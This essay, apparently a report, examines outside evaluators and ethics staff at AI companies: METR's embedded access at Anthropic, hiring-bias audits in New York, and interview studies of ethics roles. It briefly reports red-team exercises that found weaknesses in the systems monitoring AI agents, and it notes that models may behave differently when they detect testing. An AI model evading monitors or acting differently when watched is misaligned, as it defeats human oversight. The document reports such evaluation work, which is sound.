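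An auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or compute. This helps rejected job applicants, because an auditor may be able to find out whether screening software marks down carers by submitting many test applications, without seeing the vendor's code. But this works only if the vendor passes on the software's real answers. An auditor who suspects cheating needs to inspect the software itself, so the access required depends partly on how far the auditor trusts the company.

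The exact trade-offs may not carry over to real audits. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the researchers, unlike auditors, knew the right answers in advance. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources. Answering METR's question about Anthropic depended mainly on records and interviews, which the study did not vary.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up. To let others verify a slowdown, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors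 keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Amodei first argues that self-reporting is weak. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The two versions of the August report support his point.

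In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The update says evaluators need expertise and should neither own shares in the company they examine nor depend on it financially.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". He said auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents may be as helpless as one with none. He also said that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".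 Chiodo also objected to redaction. He thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold information has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects political and commercial interests to determine what stays secret.

The first two objections are hard to address together, because an evaluator who knows the staff well enough to learn what the documents leave out is also more likely to befriend them. METR's 15 interviews partly addressed the first objection, and its published criticisms are some evidence against the second. But 11 weeks is a short time, and evaluators who stay for two years may grow more lenient, as factory inspectors did at places they already knew.

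The objection to redaction has held up best. Less than two months after Chiodo and Edwards spoke, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But it let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion about the August report, so the right to redact did not give the company the power to silence METR. A neutral referee who could overrule redactions would answer much of the objection, but Anthropic's terms gave the company the final decision.

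The case for embedding is stronger on depth and speed. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in March 2026. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, which METR reported in October, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this. An outsider with access only to the public product could not have run either test.

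Speed matters because a company can use a model internally long before the public hears of it. An evaluator who visits once a year could miss several generations of models, while one who works on site can ask about a new model the day staff start using it. If METR's main estimate is right, about as much progress now happens between yearly visits as used to happen in two years.

Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good test results justify less confidence about how they will behave in ordinary use. Deeper or faster assessments do not fully solve this problem.

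### Who does the work and who pays

Few people can do this work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Developers want the same experts. Anthropic, for example, offered a job to a member of METR's team. Demand is about to rise, since the six companies that signed the White House Accord are due to hire external auditors by the end of December.

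Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to increase the supply of auditors without lowering standards. Small organisations could form consortia, with one providing security experts and another providing experts in testing models. An accreditation programme could certify auditors in particular specialities, and a body like the one that inspects American accountants could check their work. People who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The wait would protect auditors' independence, but it would also keep some of the few qualified people from doing work they could do.

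Scarcity also affects which questions assessors choose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. METR's work on research acceleration addresses risks that could be catastrophic, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant understand the software that scored her.

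METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from Anthropic for its assessments. It said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. Donor funding is good for an assessor's independence, but it would be hard to extend to a whole industry because it relies on donors continuing to give. Commercial auditors can grow with demand, but they depend on the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and for auditors to disclose all their financial ties in the meantime. In Accenture's case, readers would want to know what other business it does with Anthropic.

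METR still depends on developers for access to their models. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to models and free use of them. It uses these for research as well as assessments. A developer that disliked a report could not cut METR's budget, but it could decline to take part in the next assessment.

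## What the people in these roles report

METR can publish at least some of what it sees inside AI companies, but ethics staff and commercial auditors usually can't. Much of the evidence about their work therefore comes from researchers who interviewed them and withheld their names. The interviews help explain why a sound objection or an unwelcome finding may never reach the public.

### Ethics staff and the launch date

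Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people at large technology companies with offices in California. Most had some responsibility for ethics, and nearly all said their job existed because of outside pressure after a run of scandals. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Yet their companies rewarded other employees for revenue, launches and clicks.

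*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on AI ethics, and about 40 hours of industry talks, conferences and webinars. One co-author worked at Google. Both studies describe the early years of the profession, but they give the clearest account of why ethics staff often failed to change a product even when their colleagues liked and agreed with them.

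Ethics staff had no power to stop a release. Product managers controlled the schedule and the money, so if a model's training data turned out to be biased, ethics staff might have to persuade the product team to pay for better data from its own budget. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help the team make a better product.

Product teams also tended to ask for advice only after training the model, just before launch. An objection at that point could mean missing the deadline, whereas the same advice might have been easy to follow at the design stage. Similarly, an ethics officer at a company buying screening software can easily ask for a test of how it treats career breaks before the company signs the contract, but will have much less influence once recruiters are waiting to use the software.

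Companies also set targets that ethics work couldn't easily meet. It is harder to count the users a product didn't harm than the users it gained. An intern at a company that depended on keeping people engaged had to look for proof that slowing its product down would cost less than leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company had no reason to slow it down. Engineers asked ethics staff what fairness score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

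Without formal power, ethics staff needed a senior manager to support them, and sometimes no vice-president would. They could also lose a good ally in a reorganisation, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

All this made it risky for individuals to speak up. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees said the pressure fell hardest on people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Managers who never asked for advice did not face the same risk. A director at another company, which academics had repeatedly criticised for racial bias in its algorithms, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and problems rarely came up.

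### What newer studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. In the earlier studies, ethics work usually depended on a few employees who took it up on their own initiative. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated engineers, designers and policy analysts, routine fairness tests, and committees that review projects. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. In one of the studies, a researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

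More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI. The share of companies that neglect it could differ, since many of the studies cover several companies and researchers may choose to study places with problems. Still, the finding suggests that new job titles haven't removed this old obstacle. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well, but their employer has an interest in how it looks.

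Lack of knowledge is also a problem. Many practitioners in one study ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. An ethics officer who relied on their report would be approving tests that the practitioners themselves didn't understand.

A workplace study suggests that more authority wouldn't solve everything. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; RAI means responsible AI), researchers sat in on meetings at one technology organisation and interviewed two staff who championed its governance process and three data scientists. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found a more urgent problem, which was that many of the intended users felt the process had little to do with them. Five interviews at one organisation can't show how common this is, but even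 an officer with a veto depends on engineers to mention the projects that might need to be stopped.

### New York's auditors and their data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in New York City's hiring audits between July and December 2023. Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had commented on the city's draft rules, and not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part.

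Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. The law requires employers to have an audit, but the vendor often holds the records. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be aggressive to get the data. Confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors also made data harder to get. Vendors have some legitimate worries. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders who can only send questions to a model may still be able to copy it or extract some of its training data.

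The data that auditors did receive was sometimes poor. One client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women, because about half of Americans are. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the city's rules forbid. Other clients claimed their tools couldn't be biased because they had never collected data on race or sex.

The rules also gave auditors a lot of freedom to choose which records to test. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could very easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results". The interviewees said they would never do this, but an applicant reading the published table couldn't tell whether an auditor had.

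Clients often reacted badly to poor results. The same auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the hope that they had sent the wrong data. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. According to *Null Compliance*, interviewees also believed that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, although only nine of the 386 ratios the Cornell team found in public were below its threshold. The auditors may overestimate how many tools fail, since companies that suspect a problem may be more likely to hire an auditor. But auditors also see unpublished results, so their impression is a good reason not to treat the published ones as typical.

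### What auditors think their reports prove

For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies or sold them auditing software, and the other five audited their own AI.

Many of these auditors had no specific way to tell whether an audit had succeeded, and some had never thought about it. When pressed, they mentioned finishing the report, reducing a measure of bias, or seeing the client follow their advice. But in an earlier survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

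Many interviewees doubted that they were doing "true" auditing, because the work overlapped so much with consulting. They wrote their reports almost entirely for the client. One internal auditor had expected to define fairness, measure it, and declare each model fair or unfair, but gave up the idea after reading more about the subject. Another worried that technical tests create a false belief that engineers can solve what is really a governance problem.

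New York's auditors disagreed about what the job allows. Two rejected the title because they also gave advice, which paid better, and they thought an auditor should only judge. Others argued that working closely with clients improved the data and therefore the audit. They may be right about the data, but an auditor who has helped a client prepare has a stake in the result. Some employers went further and had another department of their own do the audit, arguing that it was independent.

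Davis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a review of published work. Most of the audits they covered had no external, independent auditor and resembled evaluations more than formal audits. Members of the public in the British focus groups, however, took "audit" to mean a thorough, regular check. Auditors seem to claim less for their reports than the public would assume. A cautious reader would take such a report to mean that someone ran certain tests, at a certain time, on data the client supplied.

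Auditors don't usually write for the people a system judges. One New York interviewee said that job candidates and companies have very different needs and that it wasn't the auditors' responsibility to satisfy both. Schiff and colleagues found that auditors rarely spoke to members of the public. A rejected applicant is therefore unlikely to find a report that answers her question, even if the auditor was scrupulous.

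### Fewer ethicists, more governance staff

Technology companies began cutting ethics teams before the job market for ethicists weakened. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed almost all of the team that studied the ethics of its algorithms. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team a few months later, though it kept a separate office that writes its responsible AI rules.

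The World Economic Forum stressed the importance of the new profession of AI ethicist in 2021, but by 2025 ethicists were "scrounging for work", according to the headline of The Star's *AI ethicists were supposed to be a booming job category*. Lisa Talia Moretti, a British-based academic and consultant who had helped companies adopt AI humanely and profitably, found that jobs in the field had "fallen off a cliff", the article reports. The Hustle's *There’s no time for ethics in the AI arms race* contrasts the ethicists' dismal prospects with the enormous pay of some other AI specialists.

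Yet the IAPP's 2025 survey found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. Both accounts could be true if employers had moved the work to people with other titles. Donig's *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs* separates technical jobs (responsible tech) from those dealing with moral questions about harms and benefits (ethical tech) and those covering civic, regulatory and policy work (public interest tech). Demand could fall for one kind of job while growing for the others.

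The most dramatic figure supporting this comes from a short summary of *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* (2025), which says that ethical technology roles fell from 58% of jobs in the responsible technology field in 2021 to 8% in 2025. The number of these roles probably fell too, since the whole field would have had to grow more than sevenfold in four years to keep it steady, which seems unlikely. But the category also includes algorithmic auditors and diversity specialists, and many American companies cut back on diversity work in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI.

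Counting the skills that employers ask for would be a better test than counting job titles. Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, using more than four million advertisements for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. Their data don't cover the slump that ethicists described later, so repeating the analysis with newer advertisements would help settle the matter.

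Much of the work has probably moved to engineers, lawyers and privacy staff, and some of it has probably disappeared. The work most at risk is what no law requires, such as asking whether a company should use AI for a task at all. New York's bias audit does not report results for carers, so a compliance officer could meet every legal requirement without asking how the screening software treats a career break, a question an ethicist with a broader brief might have asked.

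### Window dressing and quiet successes

Critics call many of these roles "ethics washing", meaning that companies use them to exaggerate their concern for ethics and protect their reputations. Some insiders partly agree. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Metcalf and colleagues also observed that companies didn't deal with biases their own researchers had found until someone outside the company challenged the product. Deng and colleagues describe studies in finance, health care and human resources in which companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone qualified.

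Defenders reply that the public sees only the failures. Companies seldom talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge, so the public may never learn of an ethics officer's best work. Auditors do report some successes. One helped a client remove 20 inputs from a model and adjust its settings, which greatly reduced the differences in how it treated groups. Another said clients had stopped using several of the systems she had audited, though she didn't say the audits were the reason.

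Ali and colleagues consider the charge of ethics washing too simple. They report that ethics staff won real changes, but inconsistently, because the results depended on personal relationships. This is persuasive, since a company can create a job for show and still hire someone who does it well. But it offers little reassurance to a job applicant, who can't know whether the ethics officer got on with the head of recruitment.

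The defence is also hard to check, because outsiders can't count hidden successes. A company whose ethics officer had never changed anything could say the same. Companies could answer the charge by publishing how many projects their ethics staff reviewed, changed and stopped each year, and how often managers overruled them. They wouldn't have to name the products. US federal agencies already have to publish summaries when a chief AI officer waives a safety requirement, so such disclosure should be workable.

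### The limits of interviews

Most of the people whom researchers approached did not take part.

| Study | People or invitations | Interviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | More than 150 | 25 | Under 17% |
| Schiff and colleagues | 100 | 34 | 34% |
| Groves and colleagues | 42 | 16 | 38% |

Many of the people who declined to be interviewed by Ali and colleagues cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews understate the problems if people in the worst situations were the most afraid to talk, but overstate them if people with grievances were keener to talk, and nobody can tell which effect is larger.

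Interviewers also tend to hear one side of a dispute. An ethics officer whom managers overruled may have been wrong about the product, and an auditor who blames a vendor for missing data may have asked for the wrong records. Only two of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues used controlled experiments, so this research provides little evidence on whether giving ethics officers a veto would make products fairer. It comes mainly from the United States and Europe, and only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

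None of these interview studies measured whether having an ethics officer makes the public trust a company more. The review couldn't have settled that either, because it left out research that involved only users or the public. A simple comparison of companies with and without ethics officers would be misleading, because companies often create these jobs after a scandal, and the scandal itself might make people distrust them.

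Ethics staff may also focus on different problems from those that most worry the public. In a survey that Deng and colleagues describe, people who work on AI were more inclined to prioritize fairness over performance, while the public gave more weight to safety and privacy.

An experiment could avoid the problem of scandals by describing the same employer in three ways: with no ethics officer, with one who can only advise, and with one who can block the purchase of hiring software. If both kinds of officer raised trust by the same amount, people would be responding to the job title and ignoring the officer's power to block a purchase.
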